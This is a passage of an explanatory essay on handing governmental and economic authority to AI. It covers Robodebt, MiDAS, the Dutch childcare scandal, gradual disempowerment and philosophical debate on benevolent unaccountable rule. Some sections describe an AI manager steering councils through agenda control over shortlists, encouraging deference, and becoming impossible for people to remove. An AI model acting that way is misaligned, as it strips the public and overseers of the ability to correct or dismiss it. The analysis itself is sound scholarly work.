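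The case then went to appeal. *Trump v. Slaughter* may not settle it, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the board's members have mainly local duties. Meanwhile, those three members and the one who received no notice can still approve a budget, but the law requires five votes to put another public body through the debt process.

Many Puerto Ricans disliked the board. Even so, some feared that its removal would leave them paying the electricity company's debts for decades, according to E&E News' *Trump board firings stoke fear over Puerto Rico’s energy future*. Puerto Ricans had no say in whether the board stayed.

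### Robodebt

Software, sometimes very simple software, has also taken over decisions about individuals. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared when they claimed benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt, even though the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

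Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The employer reported A$26,000 for the year, so the software assumed an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would find an overpayment of

$$0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) \times 13 = 5{,}850$$

A 10 per cent penalty would take the demand to A$6,435, although the person had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

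Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details. From September 2016, the scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the figures. The overview of the royal commission's findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how hard this was. People had to find evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, and some people never received the first letter because they had moved.

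The department knew about the errors before it started. In a test in 2014, just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The same year, lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy advised that the method might not be lawful. The proposal sent to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging.

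By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. That March, a tribunal ruled that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt. Officials complied with such rulings in individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, depended on the department for his facts. When he asked for the legal advice, officials misled him, and in his April 2017 report he accepted that the debts were accurate. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

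In August 2018, an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after its lawyers' first warning, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion of debts. Two young men caught up in the scheme had died by suicide, and their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission.

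The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion. The commission estimated actual savings of A$406 million and costs of A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, adding to this loss, and payments will continue into 2028 or later.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. Felicity de Somerville,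 who lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, much of the harm to parents who received childcare allowance came from the law and the courts, and software was used to help select the victims. The state paid most of the cost of childcare for many working parents, who had to pay the rest. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 would have to repay the full €12,000.

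From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that staff who received a high-risk file were not told why the model had chosen it. Parents couldn't find out either, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

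A family could owe tens of thousands of euros even when the all-or-nothing rule was applied correctly, so an error rate would understate the harm. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of more than €1.2 billion before any compensation for larger losses.

Warnings came from inside and outside the government. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017, the national ombudsman also recommended compensation for more than 200 families. But the country's highest administrative court had repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule and did not reverse its position until October 2019. In the meantime, journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter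 Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept raising the issue.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that ministers, parliament, officials and judges had all contributed to the injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he went on to lead the next government. Parliament itself had demanded tougher action on benefit fraud, so voters had no obvious way to punish everyone responsible. In 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

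### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which cost about $47 million, and cut its staff. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using, and gave them ten days to reply. If they did not reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud with no human involved.

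The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. Someone wrongly accused over a $1,000 benefit would owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in August 2015, after less than two years and soon after victims had sued in federal court. It later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed 93 per cent. It also reviewed about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and reversed 44 per cent. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, having a person take part does not make a system safe if nearly half of its accusations are wrong.

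The state refunded about $21 million, but many victims had already gone bankrupt or lost their homes. Michigan's highest court did not confirm until 2022 that they could claim damages for the violation of their rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, paid by taxpayers as in Flint, and a judge gave it final approval in 2024, more than ten years after the system began.

### AI systems with official titles

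Two governments have since given AI systems formal economic roles. One system is Diella, Albania's AI minister for public procurement. People decide the tenders, and the government plans to keep it that way. The September 2025 decree that created the post made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running Diella. Parliament can question Rama and vote him out, so the legal position is clearer than the title "minister" suggests.

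Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that it could not take bribes, but people still write the software and decide what information it receives. In December 2025, a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations did not concern Diella's own decisions, but software that cannot take bribes would be of limited use against corruption if its developers could make it favor certain bids.

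In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The fund owns much of the country's energy, transport and mining industry. SKAI was to analyse proposals using the fund's past decisions and internal documents. Under Kazakh company law, only a natural person can be a director, so the legal status of SKAI's vote is doubtful, and the human directors remain liable for what the board decides.

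SKAI's vote would matter only when the other directors were almost evenly divided. SKAI could influence many more decisions through its analysis, which the directors read before they vote. If they rely on that analysis and an investment fails, they will still have to answer for a judgement they may not be able to explain.

### Why the alarms failed

In the worst of these cases, officials had good evidence of the problem long before they stopped. The Australian department had measured its own error rate, a Dutch lawyer had written down what her employer had done wrong, and Flint's council had voted to change the city's water supply. To act on these warnings, the people who received them would have had to admit a mistake, give up expected savings or contradict a minister. They changed course when outsiders gathered their own evidence or a court forced them to.

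Robodebt and MiDAS also undermined fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected. Both systems treated people who failed to reply as debtors or fraudsters, so silence looked like success. The people least able to object, such as those who had moved house or were ill, were the most likely to be told they owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, published rules and a body to audit automated decisions.

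A capable AI would probably not make errors as crude as averaging a year's income. But as a system improves, officials have more reason to dismiss the complaints that remain. Suppose 50 per cent of people complain when the system decides their case wrongly, and 5 per cent complain when it decides correctly. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, about 9 per cent of complaints are justified. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, about 1 per cent are. At that lower error rate, ten million decisions would still include 10,000 wrong ones, and it would be much harder to tell which complaints came from the people affected.

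These cases also overrepresent failure, because governments hold inquiries into disasters. Washington, D.C., had a financial control board from 1995. After the city balanced its budget four years in a row, the board handed its powers back to elected officials in 2001, with far less publicity than Flint received. Denmark has long calculated most people's income tax automatically from what employers and banks report. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, used random audits of Danish taxpayers and found almost no evasion on this income. Robodebt used similar data, but the data suit Denmark's purpose because income tax depends on a year's total.

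Random audits, a kind of police patrol, avoid this bias because they examine cases whether or not anyone has complained. They can also find failures that never become scandals. Robodebt's victims eventually learned that something was wrong because they got a letter or heard from a debt collector about money they were said to owe. But if an AI manager wrongly sent a new clinic to another town, the people who should have got it might never know.

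## When does delegating authority turn into losing it?

People who delegate a decision keep their authority only while they can take the decision back. With an AI manager, they would need to be able to notice that it had decided badly, agree among themselves to reverse the decision, enforce the reversal, and manage without the AI if necessary. If they lose any one of these abilities, they have lost their authority, even if they still hold it legally.

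Delegation can go wrong in several ways. People might never notice a mistake, such as a clinic going to the wrong town. They might struggle to agree on new instructions, as the European Union's 27 governments would if they tried to change their central bank's mandate. They might agree but be unable to enforce their decision, as happened when Flint's council voted to change the city's water. Or they might be unable to manage without the AI, as in a country where it distributed the heating oil and officials had forgotten how.

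Being good at three of these things does little to make up for being bad at the fourth. If people succeed at each one nine times out of ten, they succeed at all four about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If officials lose so much skill that they could manage without the AI only one time in ten, the figure falls to about 7 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because people who cannot enforce a decision have little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

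The loss of authority may be temporary. Flint eventually got its old water back because people outside the city could still overrule its manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Even then, people could keep their formal authority, with parliaments still meeting and voting.

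### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could lose its authority without anyone seizing it. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps.

One argument starts from the claim that governments and markets serve people fairly well today. People control these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions also depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their labour.

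If AI does most work more cheaply than people, much less money will go to workers. Firms that insist on having people make decisions will lose business to firms that don't, so even owners who prefer human managers will come under pressure to replace them. People will also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make AI harder to do without.

Governments depend on people too, starting with their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. If it neglects schools so badly that people earn a tenth less, it loses 8% of its revenue. If 95% of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies and only 5% from people's work, the same neglect would cost it only 0.5%. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Automated police and officials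 would make a government less dependent on anyone's consent.

The obvious remedies may just move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them for it.

People could lose authority over the economy even if no AI seeks power. Each company and ministry could simply be handing decisions to AI because that works best for it at the time. Living standards might rise for years, so few people would object. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

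The argument that delegating authority can mean losing it is mainly about enforcement. Today, if an AI manager or the officials running it ignored an order from parliament, people could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to carry out instructions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would suffer losses in a conflict, but only while those losses are large compared with what the strong party can produce. Once they are not, enforcing the law would depend on another AI or on a constraint inside the first one.

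### Objections and replies

Institutions have often treated people terribly while depending on their work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom spread in Russia because labour was scarce, which gave landowners a reason to stop peasants from leaving. China's government needed its peasants' grain in 1959 and still let millions of them starve. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote.

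Kulveit and colleagues accept that past institutions did abhorrent things, but argue that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they could not run without people. Pensioners may also be a special case, since they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. History seems to support a weaker version of the argument, that being needed gives people power only if they are also free to organise or leave.

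*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that people would still own the companies. Even if nobody earned wages, shareholders would receive the profits, and governments could impose a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income that AI systems kept. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers. The essay therefore predicts that power would end up with a few people rather than with no one. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why politicians would not win elections by promising to give people more.

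One reply is that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Another is that wealth does not guarantee influence when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Formal powers can also become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. British kings noticed when they were losing their powers, however. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

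This objection does little to reassure anyone who wants an AI manager to answer to the public, because if just a few hundred shareholders and officials could correct the AI, it would be accountable only to them.

A third objection is that well-designed AI would stop the gradual loss of authority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a truthful AI would warn people, who would have time to respond because the process is slow. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve exactly this problem.

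Such an AI would help people notice what was happening, but they would still have to agree on what to do. Every company's AI could truthfully tell its owner that humanity was losing control, and that a company that held back alone would go bankrupt. The critic replies that only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate, and that AI could help them negotiate. That is plausible, but an AI that faithfully served a ministry might not help citizens limit the ministry's power.

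Other critics doubt that AI will replace people so completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even an AI as capable as a human would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. AI has advanced so quickly that it would be unwise to count on a long pause. But if courts or negotiations still needed people, those people would keep some leverage.

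### What oil money did to democracy

Some governments already need their people less than others. A state funded by oil can keep taxes low, and a few thousand workers can produce most of its income. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect such states to be less democratic.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some evidence for three explanations. Oil-rich governments could win support with low taxes and generous spending, they could afford larger security forces, and their people were slower to move into jobs that tend to make citizens better educated and harder to control.

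Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was not a democracy before it found oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make a country more authoritarian. In some of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

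In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the same data and found that oil did little to prevent democracy before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then took over their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil-rich dictatorships became less likely to turn into democracies. This shift explains both sets of results fairly well, though the evidence for it covers a shorter period and fewer countries.

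The comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace many of them. It may also overstate the danger to existing democracies, because the evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is much stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it has kept them.

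The change in the 1970s suggests that it matters who receives the money. An AI manager that collected the profits of a whole economy and decided who got them would concentrate revenue much as a national oil company does. If private owners received the profits instead, they might share them just as unequally, but a government could not use the money as easily to buy support.

### Counting who can decide

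Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure the loss of human influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure based on decisive coalitions, which also appear in the proof of Arrow's theorem. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

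Suppose a council of five people decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a question, so the council has ten smallest decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three. The RAND model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. The table shows how these would change if the council gave an AI different roles.

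| Arrangement | Smallest decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions that include the AI | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority rule | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| The AI replaces one person | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI joins as a sixth member | 15 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Five people vote, but the AI has a veto | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| The AI decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

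If the AI has a veto, nothing can pass without its agreement, although it still needs three people to pass anything. The council keeps its authority as long as any three members can abolish the veto, because they can then still enforce a reversal. They lose that power if abolishing the veto also requires the AI's agreement.

Replacing the first of the five people with an AI removes more all-human majorities than the next two replacements together, even though people still hold four of the five seats. The number of possible three-person majorities made up only of humans falls from ten to four with the first replacement, to one with the second, and to zero with the third.

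Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose influence. Organisations can remove people from decisions (human disenfranchisement), give AI systems a say (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems choose which options people see (AI agenda control). In the end state of their model, a single smallest coalition can decide every choice.

The three metrics work only if people read them together. A five-person council that required unanimity would also have a single smallest decisive coalition, but that coalition would include all five people. The metrics also count an official as an independent human even if that official signs whatever the AI recommends.

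Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests practical warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These signs are useful but ambiguous, because overrides would also become rarer if the AI made fewer mistakes.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. A benevolent AI might well agree to return power, but people might still lack the skills to use it.

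### Power without a vote

Agenda control would leave every number in the table unchanged. Suppose the five council members can fund one of four projects: clinics, a railway, a port or a stadium. In a vote between any two, the one listed earlier would win. If the council saw all four, it could find out that clinics were the most popular choice.

But an AI screens the proposals and presents only the two it considers most practical. The railway wins if the AI presents it with the port, and the port wins if the AI presents it with the stadium. By choosing the shortlist, the AI can get any project it wants, though to get the stadium it must pair it with something worse. The people vote freely each time, and any three of them can still decide between the two options, but they don't know that they could have had clinics.

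Somebody has to write a shortlist, and human officials have always influenced decisions by choosing what goes on it. Council members can usually ask another department or an angry clinic director what the officials left out. This would be harder if every department relied on the same AI.

Agenda control is even more powerful when people dislike the alternative to the proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 with a model of an official who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the middle voter wants to spend 100 on schools, and spending will fall to 60 if voters reject the official's budget. The official can propose 139 and win, because 139 is 39 too high while 60 is 40 too low. If spending would fall to 20 instead, the official can get 179. Romer and Rosenthal later found evidence of this pattern in Oregon school districts, where spending could fall very low if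 voters approved no budget.

If a country let an AI manage its economy, the alternative to accepting the AI's plan might be to run the economy without the AI. As people became less able to do that, they would have to accept worse plans. The parliament would then find it harder to reject a bad decision, even if it kept all its legal powers.

### Parliaments that gave up their powers

Parliaments have sometimes voted to give their powers away. On 23 March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to pass the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without parliament. On 10 July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, the French parliament voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain write a new constitution.

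In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff argues that many of the members who voted for this did not know what to do and tried to work out what their colleagues would do. When respected leaders stayed silent or recommended a yes vote, the doubters concluded that they were alone. Ermakoff finds the usual explanations inadequate: that members were afraid, misjudged what would happen, or secretly agreed with the new rulers. Fear certainly mattered, since armed Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the German deputies and the government had arrested or driven out the Communists, but frightened people do not all act alike.

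The German vote shows why this mattered. The governing parties cast 340 of the 359 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, and 104 deputies from other parties also voted yes. To defeat the law, at least 86 of those 104 would have had to vote no. The largest of these parties, the Catholic Centre Party, had 72 deputies present, so it could not have stopped the law alone. Several of its members opposed the law in private but voted yes to keep the party united.

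Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how this can happen. Imagine 100 legislators who would all like to object. One will object alone, a second will object if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on. The first objection leads to the second, and eventually all 100 object. But if the second legislator becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first objects, although the group's opinions have hardly changed.

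Even if every legislator privately doubted an AI manager, they could fail to act together because none of them wanted to be the first to blame it for a recession. Regular votes on renewing the AI's mandate would help, because they would all have to take a position at the same time.

The comparison also has limits. The German and French parliaments acted under threat or after a military defeat, whereas a well-meaning AI would not use armed men to threaten legislators. Each parliament also handed over its powers in a single vote on a known date. An AI manager might gain its powers through hundreds of small contracts and rule changes, none of which seemed important enough to fight over.

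Written limits did not save either parliament. The Enabling Act protected the existence of both German chambers, but the Nazis, who were the only legal party by July 1933, abolished the upper chamber in 1934. The act was also to expire after four years, but an expiry date protects people only if they can still refuse a renewal. When the German parliament met to renew the act in 1937, nobody in it could refuse. The French law required the nation to approve Pétain's constitution, but that approval never took place.

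### Losing the skill to check and to take over

A parliament that voted to take back control of an AI manager would need people who could do the AI's work. If 10 per cent of the officials who know how to distribute fuel leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 12 per cent of the original group are left after 20 years.

Skills can also fade while people are still in their jobs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that highlighted suspicious areas on the screen, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload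 may explain some of the drop.

Relying on AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming tool that was new to them, and randomly chose half to have an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. But developers who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

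Deference to an AI also makes its mistakes harder to notice. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Some of the doctors got advice containing deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors were free to ignore the chatbot and knew it could be wrong, but they scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who got correct advice.

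In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs of everyday deference. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few later regretted it. Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

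Two of their other findings are more worrying. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were giving ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. An AI that learned from approval might therefore learn to encourage deference, and people might not welcome the warnings that defenders of truthful AI rely on.

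This study is about personal choices, not government, and its authors stress that losing a skill is not always harmful. Their example is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s but started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack the satellite system. The navy did not expect its officers to need the old skill on an ordinary day, but it wanted them to be able to find their way home if the satellites failed.

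AI may also help people check those in power. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and the politician's past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. The same tools could check an AI manager's claims, provided they did not share its sources and mistakes.

### Who ends up with the power

Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2023 Project Syndicate article that the concentration of power would be a major worry even if an AI could do everything a market does. His example is the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information to allocate food properly but used it to take as much grain as possible. Better information would have helped him do this more effectively.

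Stalin was far from benevolent, so the example does not refute the case for a well-meaning AI. But it is a warning about who might control that AI later. A system that tracks what every farm produces would be as useful to a government that wanted to punish a region as to one that wanted to feed it.

Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep power dispersed. A few large companies lead the development of AI, and much of humanity could get its information from the same model. He therefore reverses Hayek's argument and calls for regulation to keep the economy decentralised. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that the huge investments AI requires give technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators.

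Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share the worry about political power and add that a more efficient, centralised economy could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. A café manager who only carries out headquarters' plan has little reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. After a few years, nobody may be able to run the café without headquarters. People would gain efficiency but become less able to manage alone.

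In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson describes more specifically how this could affect democracy. He divides workers into networkers, who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be present to look after people and places. Networkers receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send instructions to others. Twentieth-century technology created many such jobs, and Myerson thinks the educated middle class they supported may have helped democracy spread.

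AI can learn to do almost any job a person can do over the internet, so networkers are now the most exposed. Myerson fears a world of larger organisations "directed by a smaller number of people". The remaining workers might be essential in their own towns but have little say in large decisions. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, so that people still have a reason to develop their abilities.

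Myerson also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025), he argues that local democracy is what holds democracies together. One reason, which he gave in *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (2006), is that a mayor who governs well can build a reputation and then run for national office. Voters unhappy with a national leader then have a proven alternative, which gives the leader a reason to do better.

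The same reasoning applies to an AI manager. A city that ran its own buses or water would keep people who knew how to do the work, and other cities could compare its results with the AI's. Its council would also give people a place to organize objections. But local control can also fail. Detroit's elected mayor was corrupt, poor towns may not be able to afford good staff, and a council without legal powers can do little, as in Flint. Cities would also have to avoid all relying on the same AI, because councils that took the same advice would probably make the same mistakes.

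## Would a benevolent manager be acceptable if people could not dismiss it?

Suppose an AI manager has run a country's economy for thirty years. Unemployment is low, nobody goes cold in winter, and even its critics admit that no elected government did as well. But people can no longer remove it, whether they lost that power gradually or gave it up in a vote. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything would be wrong with this arrangement if the ruler were human.

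### Judging a government by its results

Instrumentalists think that only results can justify a form of government. Richard Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, argues that people should judge a regime by comparing its consequences with those of the available alternatives. On this view, an AI manager that reliably did better than elected politicians should govern, and nobody would have a right to vote independent of the results.

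In one of Arneson's examples, five strangers share a rope high on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced mountaineers, and the other two are novices who ask for an equal vote on the route. Arneson thinks the novices have no right to one, because their mistakes would endanger everyone. He would still let the mountaineers decide if the mountain were so tall that the five would spend their whole lives climbing down it, so he doesn't limit his view to emergencies.

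Arneson would let the novices untie the rope and go their own way if this put nobody else at serious risk, so his argument isn't about protecting them from themselves. But a vote on the route, like a vote on taxes or hospitals, gives the voter a share of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a right to share in decisions if their taking part makes those decisions worse in ways that seriously harm others.

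The strongest argument for accepting a benevolent manager that people cannot dismiss is the suffering that bad elected governments cause. If mistakes in health and economic policy killed 10,000 people a year under an elected government but would kill 1,000 under the AI, keeping the elected government would mean 9,000 more deaths a year. Some of the dead would be children who had no vote, and others would have voted against the policies that killed them. Anyone who still defends elections has to explain to the families why elections justify those additional deaths.

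Real democracies have had victims of this kind. Arneson describes a society much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where Catholics can vote and speak freely, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them. He also doubts that today's voters will make the sacrifices needed to protect future generations from climate change.

The five climbers all want to get down alive, whereas citizens disagree about what the economy is for. Arneson also doubts that anyone can design a neutral test to identify rulers who know what justice requires and aren't merely clever. Even if someone could, he adds, expert rule might produce better laws but worse lives, because voting may make people more public-spirited. "I am for democracy, on instrumental grounds", he writes. His argument supports an AI manager only if the manager produces better results, including in its effects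 on people's skills and habits.

### Living under a kind master

Republican political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome, holds that a free person has no master. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Republicans call this domination, meaning subjection to a power that can interfere in a person's life at will, even if it never does.

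In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit is most concerned with power over the basic liberties, such as moving house, making contracts and obtaining material resources. An AI that decided who got loans and fuel would have power over several of these liberties. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this theory to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes. On his account, a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it and, in the last resort, overthrow it. He thinks people could not do this to a superintelligence.

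People already depend on many things they cannot dismiss, such as the weather and the world price of oil. Pettit argues that this doesn't make them unfree, because freedom requires independence from another's will, not from circumstances. A farmer may need rain as badly as a slave needs the master's permission, but the farmer doesn't have to please anyone to get it. An AI manager seems closer to a master than to the weather. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal across changing circumstances, guided by a picture of its surroundings, and on that definition states and companies have wills too.

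The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that, on Pettit's theory, domination would be everywhere, since any large group of people could band together against you. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that already has power over you from the mere possibility that one might form. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This reply defends Pettit's theory, but it doesn't clear the AI manager of domination, because the manager would already exist and have that power.

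Arneson gives a harder case, in which a troll living under a bridge could stop anyone from crossing but has a fixed disposition never to do so, and everybody knows this. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the people who cross. Yet they can look it in the eye without fear, so they seem to pass Pettit's own test. Pettit can answer that their safety still depends on the troll's character rather than on anything they control. That is true, but if they were certain of its character, it is hard to say what they would lack apart from that control.

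Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) makes a similar point about religion. If Sparrow is right, people should not want a perfectly good God to exist, because they could not overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject part of Sparrow's argument. But this God is good by definition, whereas people would have to infer an AI's goodness from what it did.

An AI manager might also reduce domination at work and at home. If it paid everyone a secure income, workers could leave bullying employers, and wives could leave controlling husbands. Arneson argues that if only an undemocratic regime could free people from such private masters, and the regime never abused its own power, then reducing domination would itself be a reason to accept it. The first condition is the weak point, because elected governments already pass employment laws and pay benefits. A defender of the AI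 would have to show that those governments could not go far enough.

### Why knowing best may not be enough

David Estlund, an American philosopher, thinks instrumentalists fail to justify the step from knowing better to having authority. In *Expert/boss fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he grants that some people know better than others what the government should do, but asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing that a patient should stop smoking doesn't entitle a doctor to lock up the cigarettes.

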